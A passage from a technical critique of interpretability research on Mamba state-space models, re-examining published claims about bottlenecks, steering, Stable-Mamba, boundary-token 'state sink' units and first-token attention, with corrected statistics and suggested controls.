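Mohan and colleagues also intervened on coordinates one at a time. Only a small fraction of the coordinates in each Mamba layer had a large effect on the output, while in GPT-2 the effect was spread more evenly. Mamba's activations were much smaller on average than GPT-2's, but the cumulative effects were similar. This is another case where response and dependence differ, and it is a good reason not to use one absolute threshold for both models.

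They offer a mathematical argument for the difference in size. A transformer's attention weights sum to 1, while Mamba's shrink as the state decays, so they conclude that Mamba's outputs must be smaller. This holds only if Mamba's weights add up to less than 1, which their typical values don't guarantee. They put B and C between 0.1 and 1, and Δ between 0.01 and 0.1. With constant values and a long text, the weights through one state coordinate add up to

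C B (Δ + Δ exp(AΔ) + Δ exp(2AΔ) + …) = C B Δ / (1 − exp(AΔ))

Suppose Δ is 0.05 and A takes its starting values of −1 to −16 across the 16 coordinates. The weights add up to about 3.8 if B and C are both 1, but only about 0.04 if both are 0.1. The argument also assumes that the vectors being weighted have similar lengths in the two models. Mamba's architecture therefore does not guarantee the smaller activations that were measured.

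Mohan and colleagues compare the sensitivity of Mamba and GPT-2 using the Lipschitz constant of a layer, which is the largest factor by which the layer can magnify a small change in its input. They report averages of 3,522.67 for Mamba and 251.46 for GPT-2 and say the first is 25.71 times the second, but it is actually 14.0 times. Mamba's standard deviation is 6,964, about twice its average, so a few extreme layers probably dominate the comparison.

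### Overlap between facts

To look for units that hold knowledge, Mohan and colleagues selected a set of coordinates for each fact, such as the capital of France, and measured the Jaccard overlap between the sets. Overlap was high in the early layers of both Mamba and GPT-2 and fell with depth, much further in GPT-2. They conclude that Mamba's knowledge is more consistent across layers.

The sets differ greatly in size, however, so the table compares three of the published overlaps with the overlap expected by chance between sets of the same sizes. The chance overlaps and the last-layer counts are calculated from the published figures.

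| Model and layer | Share of coordinates in each set | Published overlap | Overlap expected by chance | Shared coordinates | Shared by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba, first layer | 98% | 0.97 | 0.97 | About 744 | 744 |
| Mamba, last layer | About 75% | 0.72 | 0.60 | About 480 | About 430 |
| GPT-2, last layer | 18% | 0.38 | 0.10 | About 76 | 25 |

In Mamba's first layer, the criterion selected nearly every coordinate for every fact, so it found no specialised units. In the last layers, Mamba's sets share about 12% more coordinates than expected by chance, while GPT-2's share about three times as many as expected by chance.

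Another way to correct for chance is to calculate (J − J_chance)/(1 − J_chance), which measures how far the overlap is from its chance level, as a fraction of the distance from that level to 1. This gives 0.30 for Mamba and 0.31 for GPT-2, so the two models are about equally consistent on this measure. Neither correction supports the claim that Mamba is more consistent.

Even the overlap above chance may have little to do with knowledge. If a few coordinates have unusually large values on every text, the procedure may select them for every fact. Comparing the overlap between related facts with the overlap between unrelated facts would help show how much of it is specific to the topic.

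The ablation results for facts have a similar weakness. Mohan and colleagues summarise them with a 394.1% rise in Mamba's perplexity, which they take as evidence that the ablated circuits are necessary for recalling facts. This rise multiplies perplexity by 4.94, or adds 1.6 nats to the loss. The 394.1% figure also appears in their results for a single relation, P449, which is Wikidata's label for a programme's original broadcaster. The result for one relation can't represent the results for all of them, especially if that relation is among the most affected.

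Ablating the selected units lowered GPT-2's perplexity on most relations, so the model predicted those facts better without them. The procedure therefore failed to find units that GPT-2 needs for these facts, and the results can't show that Mamba stores knowledge in fewer places than GPT-2. A better summary would give the median change over all relations, alongside the change from ablating random sets of the same number of units.

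### Universal and transferable features

Some criteria have the same name in Mamba research but measure something different. Gurnee and colleagues called a neuron universal if it recurred in copies of a model trained from different starting weights. Mohan and colleagues cite that work but measure how consistently one trained model's circuits respond to different kinds of text. They report a universality of 78%, with higher consistency on linguistic tasks (0.7 to 0.8) than on code (0.45). A unit could score high on one measure and low on the other.

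The paper also compares features between Mamba and the transformer. Activation similarity was 0.78, but functional similarity was only 0.23, and the paper classes only 5% of features as transferable. That 5% is hard to interpret without a baseline. Even among copies of the same transformer trained from different seeds, Gurnee and colleagues classed only about 1% to 4% of neurons as universal. A better baseline would be two Mamba models trained from different seeds and scored in the same way. The closest figure in the paper is that 78% of features persist across Mamba models of different sizes.

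### Are the Δ-sensitive subspaces a selection?

Mohan and colleagues looked for coordinates that reflect Mamba's recurrent dynamics, to use for steering. They recorded each coordinate's value over a large body of text and called the coordinate Δ-sensitive if its value varied enough between inputs, with a threshold of 0.01. But B, C, the gate and the token itself also vary between inputs, so this measure doesn't isolate the effect of the step size, Δ. A direct test would change Δ while holding everything else fixed.

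The paper reports that 668 of the 768 subspaces (87%) in layer 20 of Mamba-130M are Δ-sensitive. It zeroes each one separately and measures the change in how often the model's top prediction is the correct next token. The published table gives the number of subspaces in each group and lists their indices, but for the first group the stated number doesn't match the number of indices listed.

| Effect of zeroing the subspace | Number reported | Indices listed |
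|---|---|---|
| Accuracy falls by more than 10% | 27 | 127 |
| Accuracy falls by 5% to 10% | 82 | 82 |
| Accuracy falls by 2% to 5% | 326 | 326 |
| Accuracy changes by less than 2% | 155 | 155 |
| Accuracy rises by more than 2% | 78 | 78 |
| Total | 668 | 768 |

The lists together contain 768 indices, one for every coordinate in the layer. The simplest explanation is that 27 should be 127. In that case the Δ-sensitivity test excluded nothing, and the number of coordinates whose removal lowers accuracy by at least 2% is 535, not 435. If 668 is correct, the lists include 100 coordinates that failed the test, and the table doesn't identify them.

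The reported effects are also surprisingly large for single coordinates in one of 24 layers. Every published accuracy for removing whole layers or groups of coordinates is a multiple of half a percentage point, as it would be in a test with 200 predictions. If the tests of single coordinates were equally small, a change of 2 points would correspond to only four predictions, and many coordinates could be misclassified by chance.

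### The bottleneck in layer 20

Mohan and colleagues located the bottleneck with stochastic parameter decomposition (SPD), which splits a model's weights into components so that each input needs only a few of them. The table shows some of their results for layer 20 and its neighbours. KL divergence measures how much an ablation changes the model's predicted probabilities.

| Layer | Entropy | Variance | Effective rank | Gradient size | KL divergence after ablation |
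|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 1.02 | 2.30 | 6.25 | 0.811 | 1.0 |
| 20 | 1.19 | 2.63 | 7.59 | 0.072 | 813.0 |
| 21 | 0.92 | 3.59 | 6.49 | 0.790 | 1.0 |

The first and third columns are evidence against a bottleneck in layer 20. In their presentation of the work, Mohan and colleagues explain that high entropy means diverse information flow and low entropy means a bottleneck, but layer 20 has the highest entropy of the three layers. It also has the highest effective rank, which is roughly the number of directions in use. Their case for a bottleneck therefore depends on the small gradient and the very large KL divergence, which they trace to one set of parameters, the bias in the calculation of Δ.

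A KL divergence of 813 is very unlikely to be an average per token in nats. Mamba's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so if the ablated model gave every token the same probability, its divergence from the original would be at most ln 50,000, or about 10.8. The figure may be a total over many tokens or use some other scale. The contrast with layers 19 and 21 could still be real if all three figures use the same scale.

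Zeroing the bias leaves the step size above zero and can greatly increase it. Mamba computes the step size as Δ = ln(1 + exp(v + b)), where v depends on the token and b is the bias. If v is 0 and b is −4.6, Δ is 0.01. With A = −1, the state then keeps 99% of its content at each token and 90% after ten tokens. Setting b to 0 raises Δ to 0.69, so the state keeps 50% at each token and only 0.1% after ten. Because the ablation removes the channel's long memory, its large effect shows that the layer needs suitable step sizes, not that information has to pass through a narrow set of parameters.

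A single layer is unlikely to be a bottleneck, because the residual stream can carry the output of earlier layers past layer 20 unchanged.

The full model's accuracy was 63.5%. Removing the whole of layer 19 lowered it to 33.0% and removing layer 21 lowered it to 32.0%, but removing layer 20 raised it to 77.0%. Mohan and colleagues interpret the gain as the effect of removing a restriction. However, if the 13.5-point gain held on ordinary text, training could have obtained it by shrinking the layer's output matrix towards zero. A useful first step would therefore be to measure the loss on several large samples of fresh text, to rule out a peculiarity of the test text or of the way they removed the layer.

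Using the same signs, they found the bottleneck at a similar depth in other Mamba models: layer 40 of 48 in the 370M model, 41 of 48 in the 790M, 43 of 48 in the 1.4B and 53 of 64 in the 2.8B, or between 83% and 90% of the way through. This suggests that something regular happens late in Mamba models, whether or not "bottleneck" is the right word for it.

### Steering

In *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks*, Mohan and colleagues steer a model while it runs by multiplying the 435 coordinates whose ablation is harmful by 5 and the 155 neutral ones by 2, leaving the rest unchanged. They report that this improves performance by 8.27% on average across models and six benchmarks, without tuning for each task. The number of SSMs is seven in the full paper but five in the conference abstract.

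In their presentation, Mohan and colleagues describe the 8.27% as a gain in next-token accuracy. They also give a figure of about 23%, which excludes models already close to the top or bottom of the scale. In the paper, 23.32% is Mamba's average gain over the six benchmarks, and its largest gain is 17.5%, on IFEval, a test of following instructions. An average can't exceed the largest value, so the two percentages must use different scales. Perhaps one is a relative gain and the other is in percentage points.

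Another of their experiments found no gain on IFEval at all:

| What they amplified in Mamba | Next-token accuracy on IFEval |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 72.5% |
| Δ-sensitive coordinates in layer 20 | 72.5% |
| Random coordinates in layer 20 | 67.0% |
| High-variance coordinates in layer 20 | 33.5% |
| Δ-sensitive coordinates in layer 19 | 69.0% |
| Δ-sensitive coordinates in layer 21 | 59.0% |

Intervening on the chosen coordinates did less harm than intervening on the alternatives, but was no better than leaving the model unchanged. The random control is less informative than it appears, because at least 87% of the layer's coordinates count as Δ-sensitive, so most of a random set would be Δ-sensitive too. The comparison with high-variance coordinates is confounded because Mohan and colleagues took those from the layer's output projection and the Δ-sensitive ones from the SSM inside the layer,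 so both the location of the intervention and the selection criterion changed.

The multipliers were chosen by testing 17 values, from 0.1 to 100, on the Pile. Accuracy was 47.0% without steering and 48.5% with the best value, 5. Multiplying by 2 gave 47.4%, but multiplying by 1.5, a smaller change to the model, gave 43.0%. A real effect of amplification would probably change more smoothly, so the measurements may contain errors of several points. If so, the best of the 17 results will tend to overstate the true accuracy.

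The same experiment seems to contradict the ablation results. Multiplying the coordinates by 0.1, which nearly removes them, lowered accuracy by 10 points. In another experiment, also on the Pile, removing the Δ-sensitive coordinates completely raised accuracy from 63.5% to 78.0%. The coordinates and baselines differ slightly between the two experiments, but one would expect accuracy to move in the same direction in both. Testing every multiplier from 0 to 5 on one fixed sample of text would settle this.

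The reported gains are larger on longer tasks. Steering raised Mamba-130M's score from 84% to 92% on finding a fact hidden in a long text, from 66.7% to 76% on answering questions about long texts, and from 60% to 74% on Pathfinder, which asks whether a path connects two points in an image. The score stayed at 67% on a task that requires combining information from across a text.

### Stable-Mamba

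Mohan and colleagues then tested their account by training a modified architecture, Stable-Mamba, from scratch. It replaces the single recurrence in each layer with three parallel ones, whose starting decay rates favour short, medium and long memories. It also has several gates per layer, sparse attention in some layers, adaptive compression, and learned scales for the gradients and residual connections.

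Stable-Mamba beat the original model on most long-context tasks. It scored 82% on questions about long texts, compared with 66.7% for the original, and 95% on Pathfinder, compared with 60%. On finding a hidden fact it scored 90%, slightly below the steered model's 92%. The published averages for LongBench v2 are wrong because they count an accuracy of 100% as 1 instead of 100. The corrected averages are 83.8 for the original, 87.3 for the steered model and 87.5 for Stable-Mamba, which leaves the ranking unchanged.

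These gains are weak evidence for the bottleneck because so many things changed at once. Attention alone could explain some of the gains, since Dao and Gu also improved an SSM by adding a few attention layers. Stable-Mamba needs about 2.8 times as much computation per token, though parallel processing limits the increase in running time to about 9%. The presentation gives the number of added parameters as 256, but a table in the paper lists 1.77 million per layer for the three gates alone. A plain Mamba with the same number of parameters and the same training would be a fairer control. Adding the new parts at layer 10 instead of layer 20 would test whether their location matters.

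The reason given for the three recurrences also doesn't fit Mamba-1. Mohan and colleagues argue that the model has one fixed timescale, set by the bias in layer 20. But each channel has its own bias and decay rates, and Δ changes with every token. Several timescales may still help, but the original model already has them.

### Which results hold up

The procedure runs on Mamba, and intervening on the units it defines has measurable effects. Amplifying high-variance coordinates in layer 20 cut next-token accuracy by more than half, whereas amplifying the Δ-sensitive ones left it unchanged, so the effect depends on where and how one intervenes in the layer. The gains from steering on long texts are also worth trying to reproduce. None of this depends on calling the coordinates dead or specialised as Voita and colleagues defined those terms.

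Mohan and colleagues acknowledge that they focused narrowly on Mamba and that their pipeline may not generalise to other architectures, particularly very large models. They add that other metrics might work better, and that their benchmarks are fairly standard and omit tasks such as large-scale reasoning.

A closer test of whether the criteria transfer would record the gated output of each Mamba channel and the activation of each GPT-2 feed-forward neuron at every token. It would set thresholds relative to each layer, using the same rule for both models, and report each overlap alongside the overlap expected by chance. Mamba-130M and GPT-2 Small suit this design because they have the same number of these units.

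## Boundary-token units compared in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Pythia

Jiang and Zhang studied one kind of specialised unit in three architectures, whereas Mohan and colleagues applied many criteria to one small Mamba model. Jiang and Zhang identified units that respond to the marker that opens a text, ablated them in Mamba-1, Mamba-2 and Pythia (a family of openly released transformers), and compared the damage with that from ablating random sets of the same size. They registered their main predictions before the ablations, so readers can see which ones failed.

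Ablating these units was harmful in all three architectures, but Jiang and Zhang conclude that their search in Mamba-2 finds one set of heads that matters, but not the only one. An earlier version of the paper described the problem as undercounting, because a search for heads that respond to one class of token misses a larger group that responds to two classes.

### The state sink

Jiang and Zhang use the term state sink for an unusually large step size Δ at boundary tokens, mainly the opening marker and newlines. At the opening marker, there is no earlier content for a large Δ to erase, so the marker becomes the state's first content. At a newline, a large Δ erases part of the preceding text from the state, which may be useful at the start of a new paragraph.

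Unlike an attention sink, a state sink is not a sign that a unit is idle. Mamba has no softmax, so a unit can raise Δ at the marker without lowering it at any other token.

### Sorting units by their response

The classification doesn't use Δ itself but v, the input to the formula Δ = ln(1 + exp(v)), which here includes the learned offset. It has four steps:

1. Record v for every channel in Mamba-1, or every head in Mamba-2, on 30 documents from WikiText-2, a collection of Wikipedia articles.
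2. Average v over each of four classes of token: opening markers, newlines, punctuation, and words preceded by a space.
3. From each average, subtract the unit's average on a reference set of other tokens.
4. Count the classes for which the difference exceeds 0.5.

A unit is a specialist if one class passes, dual if two pass, a generalist if three or more pass, and silent if none do. The table applies the rule to four invented units.

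| Unit | Opening marker | Newline | Punctuation | Word after a space | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.1 | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.2 | First-token specialist |
| B | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.0 | Dual |
| C | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.1 | Generalist |
| D | 0.1 | 0.0 | −0.1 | 0.0 | Silent |

A unit that counts as silent can still be active. If unit D has a v of 3 on every token, its Δ is always about 3, so it writes strongly throughout. It counts as silent because its Δ is no higher at boundary tokens than elsewhere. A unit whose Δ falls sharply at the marker would also count as silent. The rule doesn't use the gate or the output matrix, so it can't show whether a unit contributes anything to the residual stream.

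Jiang and Zhang chose 0.5 because a v of 0.5 gives a Δ of 0.97, which they regard as switched on. But the rule applies this threshold to a difference in v, so a unit whose v rises from −6 to −5.4 at the marker passes even though its Δ rises only from 0.002 to 0.005.

Raising the threshold can also increase the number of units classed as specialists. At a threshold of 1, unit B becomes a first-token specialist because its response to newlines no longer counts. In Mamba-2 2.7B, the number of first-token specialists rises from 154 at 0.3 to 254 at 0.5 and 514 at 1. A study that uses this rule should therefore report results at several thresholds.

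First-token specialists are much more common among Mamba-1 channels than among Mamba-2 heads:

| Model | Unit | First-token specialists | Dual units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | Channel | 19.4% | 13.8% |
| Mamba-1 370M | Channel | 20.2% | 21.8% |
| Mamba-1 1.4B | Channel | 25.0% | 23.8% |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | Channel | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| Mamba-2 130M | Head | 4.9% | 13.4% |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | Head | 8.2% | 26.9% |
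| Mamba-2 2.7B | Head | 5.0% | 35.4% |

The averages hide large differences between layers. In Mamba-1 130M, 76% of channels in the first layer are first-token specialists, compared with 0.5% in the median layer. In the 2.8B model, the share is 10% in the first layer and reaches 92.9% in another.

### Ablating the first-token specialists

Jiang and Zhang removed the specialists' output by setting their gates to zero in all layers, then measured the loss on the first eight tokens after the opening marker. In Pythia, they zeroed the output of the selected attention heads. They chose the Mamba units on WikiText-2 and tested the same units on a sample of the Pile. The table shows the rise in loss, in nats, minus the rise for random sets of equal size.

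| Model | WikiText-2 | Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Mamba-1 130M | 3.76 | 3.76 |
| Mamba-1 2.8B | 2.13 | 1.64 |
| Mamba-2 1.3B | 1.12 | 1.11 |
| Mamba-2 2.7B | 1.84 | 2.26 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2.22 | 1.92 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 1.58 | 1.66 |

The effects are large in all three architectures and similar on both collections of text. In Mamba-2 2.7B, fixing the gates at 1 instead of 0 had an effect of 2.48 nats on both.

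In Mamba-1 130M, holding the gates open raised the loss by 26.6 nats more than the control did on WikiText-2, and by 31.5 more on the Pile. Jiang and Zhang see this as a stronger form of the same disturbance. But a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary would give a loss of only about 10.8 nats, so the open gates must have made the model confidently wrong, perhaps by flooding the residual stream with output that the gates normally block. The result shows that these gates need to stay nearly closed on many tokens, but is weaker evidence of what the channels do when they open.

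The Mamba-1 controls also cannot match the specialists layer by layer. The first layer of the 130M model has about 1,167 specialists and only 369 other channels from which to draw controls. Ablating the specialists removes about three-quarters of that layer's channels, and the layer accounts for 46% of the total effect. Some of the 3.76 nats may therefore reflect the loss of most of a layer, regardless of which channels were removed. In the 2.8B model, the first layer accounts for only 13% of the effect, but specialists are the great majority in some other layers.

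Pythia's figures need a separate caution because a different test defines its specialists. Jiang and Zhang call a Pythia head a first-token specialist if, on average, more than 10% of the attention weight from boundary tokens goes to the opening marker. This measures how much later tokens attend to the marker, whereas the Mamba test measures how a unit's writing changes at the marker.

The 10% threshold is also low. *Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) treats the first token's value vector as roughly zero, so attention to it only scales down the rest of the head's output. By that reasoning, a head that puts 10% of its attention on the marker still produces 90% of its output. In Pythia's middle and late layers, between 15% and 97% of heads meet the threshold. Many of them are probably ordinary working heads, which would explain why removing them hurts performance so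 much. The results show that both architectures contain units that respond to the marker and affect performance, but not that Pythia's heads and Mamba's units have the same function.

### A second set of heads in Mamba-2

Jiang and Zhang built a second set of equal size from the heads with the highest activations, to see whether the specialists were the only heads that mattered. In Mamba-2 2.7B, each set has 254 heads and the two share 13 (a Jaccard overlap of 0.03), about as many as two random sets of that size would share. In the 1.3B model, each set has 251 heads and they share 11, fewer than the 21 expected by chance.

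Ablating the second set nevertheless did at least as much damage. Jiang and Zhang then ablated the shared heads and the rest of each set separately. The table shows the rise in WikiText-2 loss, in nats, compared with random controls. "Newlines" means positions where the next token is a newline.

| Heads ablated | 1.3B, first tokens | 1.3B, newlines | 2.7B, first tokens | 2.7B, newlines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
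| All specialists | 0.81 | 1.76 | 1.70 | 6.79 |
| All top-activation heads | 3.22 | 8.24 | 2.40 | 7.34 |
| Only the 11 or 13 shared heads | 1.02 | 1.21 | 1.26 | 3.40 |
| Specialists without the shared heads | −1.11 | −1.29 | 0.82 | 6.58 |
| Top-activation heads without the shared heads | 2.01 | 3.53 | −0.16 | 1.68 |

The specialists' effects on first tokens are slightly smaller than in the main experiment, presumably because the random controls differ.

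These results complicate the claim that two nearly separate sets of heads carry the same effect. In the 2.7B model, both sets depend on the 13 heads they share for their effect on first tokens. Those 13 heads account for most of the specialists' effect there, and ablating the other 241 top-activation heads did no more harm than ablating random heads.

In the 1.3B model, ablating the top-activation heads still did considerable harm when the shared heads were excluded, but ablating the other 240 specialists did less harm than ablating random heads. Most of the heads labelled as specialists in that model therefore seem to have been the wrong ones. Newlines in the 2.7B model were the only case where ablating each non-overlapping set did more harm than ablating its controls, and this is the best evidence that separate sets matter.

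The effects also aren't additive. In the 2.7B model, ablating only the shared heads raised the first-token loss by 1.26 nats, and ablating only the other top-activation heads lowered it by 0.16. These changes sum to an increase of 1.10 nats, but ablating both groups together raised the loss by 2.40. Each group may partly compensate for the loss of the other, so the 241 heads aren't necessarily irrelevant.

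The effect of the random control depends on which heads it is drawn from. In the 1.3B model, random heads from outside the specialist set raised the first-token loss by 0.79 nats, while those from outside the top-activation set raised it by only 0.22. The first pool contains nearly all the top-activation heads, so it gives a harsher control. Drawing both controls from heads in neither set would make the comparison fairer.

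Jiang and Zhang describe Mamba-1 as the simpler case, where the label identifies the channels that matter. But they tried the second selection only in Mamba-2, so ablating a second set of channels might do just as much damage in Mamba-1.

### Dual heads respond alike but do a different job

Dual heads outnumber first-token specialists by seven to one in Mamba-2 2.7B. Jiang and Zhang listed every dual head's average v on the opening marker, made a second list for newlines, and computed the cosine similarity between the lists, which is 1 when they are proportional. The similarity was 0.90 for dual heads in the 1.3B model and 0.89 in the 2.7B model, compared with 0.53 and 0.54 for the specialists.

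Lists of mostly positive numbers have a high cosine similarity even if the pattern across heads differs. Suppose three heads have values of 3, 4 and 2 on the marker and 2, 3 and 4 on newlines. The similarity is 0.90, but after subtracting each list's average it is −0.5. In the real models, random heads matched for number and depth scored 0.82 and 0.86, and generalists scored 0.90 and 0.91, so the dual heads' high similarity does not distinguish them from these other heads.

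Ablation separates the two groups more clearly. The table again shows the rise in loss compared with random controls, in nats.

| Heads ablated | Loss measured on | 1.3B, WikiText-2 | 1.3B, Pile | 2.7B, WikiText-2 | 2.7B, Pile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists | First tokens | 1.12 | 1.11 | 1.84 | 2.26 |
| Dual heads | First tokens | −0.40 | −0.14 | 1.14 | 1.00 |
| Specialists | Newlines | 3.11 | 0.75 | 7.42 | 1.57 |
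| Dual heads | Newlines | −1.08 | −0.21 | −5.79 | 0.53 |

The heads that respond to newlines are thus not the ones whose removal most harms newline prediction. On WikiText-2, removing the first-token specialists harmed newline prediction far more than first-token prediction, so their name is misleading. On the Pile, removing them harmed first-token prediction more in both models. Jiang and Zhang suggest that newlines in WikiText-2 consistently mark paragraph and article breaks, while those in the Pile also separate lines of code and poetry.

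Removing the dual heads improved newline prediction by 0.87 nats. Most of the −5.79 comes from subtracting the control, because removing 1,810 random heads, over a third of the model's total, does a lot of harm.

Even the smaller improvement may not mean the model got better at predicting where newlines belong. The test scores only positions where a newline does come next, so a model that predicted newlines everywhere would get a perfect score. Ablation may have only changed how often the model predicts a newline, regardless of context. Measuring how often it predicts one in the wrong place would show whether this happened.

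In the earlier version of the paper, the case for undercounting relied partly on the dual heads' total effect. With the gates held open, ablating the dual heads in the 2.7B model did 6.4 times as much damage to first tokens on WikiText-2 as ablating the specialists, though the damage per head was slightly smaller. Raising the threshold from 0.5 to 1 reduced the ratio of total damage to 2.3, mainly because it doubled the number of specialists.

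### Step size and output

Changing the step size of the Mamba-2 specialists moved the loss by at most 0.16 nats, while suppressing their output moved it by 1.5 to 7.3 nats. The gap arises partly because an intervention on Δ leaves most of the head working. Suppose a head's learned offset is −1 and the opening marker normally raises v to 1, which gives a Δ of 1.31. Zeroing the part of v that depends on the token leaves only the offset, and Δ falls to 0.31, so the head still writes the marker at about a quarter of its usual strength.

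Suppressing the output has a much wider effect because it removes everything the head contributes, including mid-sentence. A large rise in loss therefore shows that the model depends on the head, but not that it depends on the head's response to the marker. An experimenter could test that response by setting Δ, only at the marker, to the head's usual value on other tokens. Zeroing the output only at the marker would show whether the head's immediate contribution there matters.

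### Four other measures of a sink

Jiang and Zhang also compared their specialists with the units picked out by four other measures:

- how often v exceeds 0.7
- how fast the state decays according to A
- how extreme the inputs to the recurrence are
- how much of the state survives over a long text

They predicted that at least three of the four measures would have a Jaccard overlap above 0.4 with the specialists when comparing the top 10% of units. Across seven models, the overlaps were 0.07 to 0.15, compared with about 0.05 expected by chance. The measures therefore agree slightly, but a researcher who started from a different measure would have studied mostly different units.

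The chance overlap of 0.05 assumes that both sets contain 10% of the units. If the comparison used the full set of specialists, which is 29.4% of channels in Mamba-1 2.8B, chance would give 0.08 and the overlap could never exceed 0.34, so the prediction would have been impossible to meet in that model. A set of 10% should be compared with the 10% of units that respond most strongly to the marker.

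Another registered prediction was that units with a frequently large Δ would keep less of their state. It held in the two larger Mamba-2 models, where the rank correlation was −0.44, but not in Mamba-1, where it ranged from −0.02 to 0.20. The same procedure can therefore select units with different memory properties in the two versions of Mamba.

### Finding a hidden fact

The specialists also matter for a task that has little to do with boundary tokens. Jiang and Zhang hid a fact in a 1,024-token text and asked the model to retrieve it. Before any units were removed, Mamba-1 2.8B and Mamba-2 2.7B both succeeded in all 30 attempts. Removing the first-token specialists made both models fail every time, while removing an equal number of randomly chosen units left their success rate at 100%.

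A stronger control matches the specialists on the average size of v. In each layer, Jiang and Zhang chose the same number of non-specialists as specialists, taking those with the largest average |v| over all tokens.

| Units removed | Success, Mamba-1 2.8B | Success, Mamba-2 2.7B | Loss on the answer, Mamba-1 | Loss on the answer, Mamba-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 0.10 | 0.03 |
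| First-token specialists | 0% | 0% | 8.67 | 9.70 |
| Random units | 100% | 100% | 0.18 | 0.02 |
| Units with large average \|v\| | 0% | 100% | 9.44 | 0.54 |

In Mamba-2, the specialists matter for a reason other than a large average |v|. Removing all 1,810 dual heads also did less harm than removing the 254 specialists, and left the model able to find the fact 40% of the time. In Mamba-1, however, removing the matched control did as much damage as removing the specialists, so the failure can't be attributed to the specialists' response to the marker. Jiang and Zhang suggest that several sets of channels may carry the effect in Mamba-1. This fits the data but weakens the contrast between a simple Mamba-1 and a complicated Mamba-2.

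The control was matched on |v|, which is large for two opposite kinds of unit. A v of 6 gives a Δ of 6, which erases the old state almost completely for most decay rates, while a v of −6 gives a Δ of 0.002, which preserves it for hundreds of tokens. In Mamba-1, the control may therefore have removed the channels with the longest memory, which the model would need to retrieve a fact from many tokens earlier. Matching on Δ would separate these cases.

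The average loss of 9.70 nats per answer token also suggests general damage, because it is close to the 10.8 nats expected from a uniform guess over the whole vocabulary. A model that had lost the fact but could still process the question would probably have a lower loss, since it would assign more probability to answers of the right kind. Measuring the loss on ordinary tokens in the middle of the same texts would show whether the ablation harms retrieval in particular or almost everything the model does.

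### Does sharing a step size explain the difference?

Jiang and Zhang suggest that Mamba-2 has fewer specialists because all the channels in a head share one Δ. A Mamba-1 channel can have its own response to the marker, while a Mamba-2 head may have to serve several boundary classes at once.

A simpler explanation is that heads are larger units, so averaging over many channels could hide specialists. The study tested this by dividing the channels of Mamba-1 2.8B into random groups and classifying each group by its average response.

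| Channels per group | First-token specialists | Dual groups |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29.4% | 29.6% |
| 8 | 29.9% | 27.9% |
| 64 | 29.2% | 28.0% |
| Mamba-2 2.7B heads, for comparison | 5.0% | 35.4% |

Averaging channels in random groups didn't lower the share of specialists, so it doesn't reproduce the Mamba-2 pattern. But the test becomes uninformative at 64 channels per group, the size of a Mamba-2 head. If the responses of single channels have a standard deviation of 1, the averages of random groups of 64 have a standard deviation of only 0.125, so nearly every group passes the threshold of 0.5 in a layer whose average response is 1, and almost none do in a layer whose average is 0. Jiang and Zhang found this all-or-nothing pattern, which means that at that size the share of specialists mostly reflects how many layers have a high average response. They therefore ran the ablations on groups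 of 8, where removing the specialist groups raised the first-token loss by only 0.57 nats more than the control.

Random groups are also a poor imitation of Mamba-2 heads, because the channels in a head share one Δ throughout training. Grouping channels with similar responses would imitate the heads more closely, but it would still not test the cause.

The shares of dual units give little support to the proposed explanation. If sharing Δ forces heads to handle several classes, Mamba-2 should have many more units than Mamba-1 that respond to two or more. But at similar model sizes, its share of dual units is only slightly higher, at 26.9% against 23.8% and 35.4% against 29.6%. In Mamba-2 2.7B, about 60% of heads are neither dual nor first-token specialists, compared with 41% of channels in Mamba-1 2.8B. The explanation would gain support if most of these Mamba-2 heads were generalists, but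 not if they were silent.

Having heads doesn't by itself produce many dual units. In Pythia, only 2% to 12% of heads were dual, and ablating them changed the loss by at most 0.16 nats. But Pythia's labels depend on attention weights, so comparing it with Mamba can't isolate the effect of sharing Δ. Jiang and Zhang acknowledge that head size, state size and training data could also explain the difference between the two versions of Mamba. Training two otherwise identical models, one with a separate Δ for each channel and one with a shared Δ, would directly test whether sharing Δ causes the difference.

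### A sink measured by hidden attention

*First-Token Attraction in Mamba Dynamics* (Nguyen, Nguyen-Nhat et al., 2026) looked for a sink in Falcon-Mamba-7B, using hidden attention instead of Δ. For each channel, they averaged the weights from all tokens in a text to the first token, and counted the channel as a sink if the average exceeded 0.3. They used 170 texts of 16 tokens each and sampled 200 of the 4,096 channels in every layer. The share of sink channels rose with depth, and the first token scored higher than any other position.

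A large Δ at the first token raises that token's hidden attention weight, but the weight also depends on how long the state lasts. The table compares two invented channels with A = −1 and B = C = 1.

| | Channel with long memory | Channel with short memory |
|---|---|---|
| Δ at the first token | 1 | 1 |
| Δ at every later token | 0.01 | 0.5 |
| Rise in v at the first token | 5.1 | 0.97 |
| Weight on the first token at token 16 | 0.86 | 0.0006 |
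| Average weight on the first token | 0.93 | 0.16 |

Both channels pass Jiang and Zhang's threshold of 0.5 for the rise in v, but only the one with long memory counts as a sink under the hidden-attention criterion. The two criteria could therefore select quite different channels in the same model.

The threshold of 0.3 also has no fixed meaning, because multiplying a Mamba-1 layer's hidden attention weights by ten and dividing its output matrix by ten leaves the layer's output unchanged. The increase with depth may partly reflect larger weights in later layers. The threshold also excludes negative weights, so a channel with an average weight of −0.5 on the first token doesn't count as a sink, even though it draws heavily on that token.

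Nguyen and colleagues also apply softmax to the attention maps they show, which hides negative contributions. For example, weights of 2, 0 and −2 become 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02, even though the first and third tokens have equally strong effects in opposite directions.

The comparison between positions is more convincing, because decay lowers the first token's weight. If a channel wrote and read every token equally and kept 80% of its state at each step, the average weight on the first of 16 tokens would be 30% of the weight on the last. For the first token to score highest, the model must write or read it more strongly than the others.

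To explain the sink, Nguyen and colleagues treat each token as a direction that changes continuously as it passes through the layers. The first token receives information only from itself, and in the simplified model its direction stays fixed. Every later token receives a contribution from the first at every depth. In the simplest case of two tokens, the cosine similarity f between them changes with depth t as

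df/dt = a f (1 − f²)

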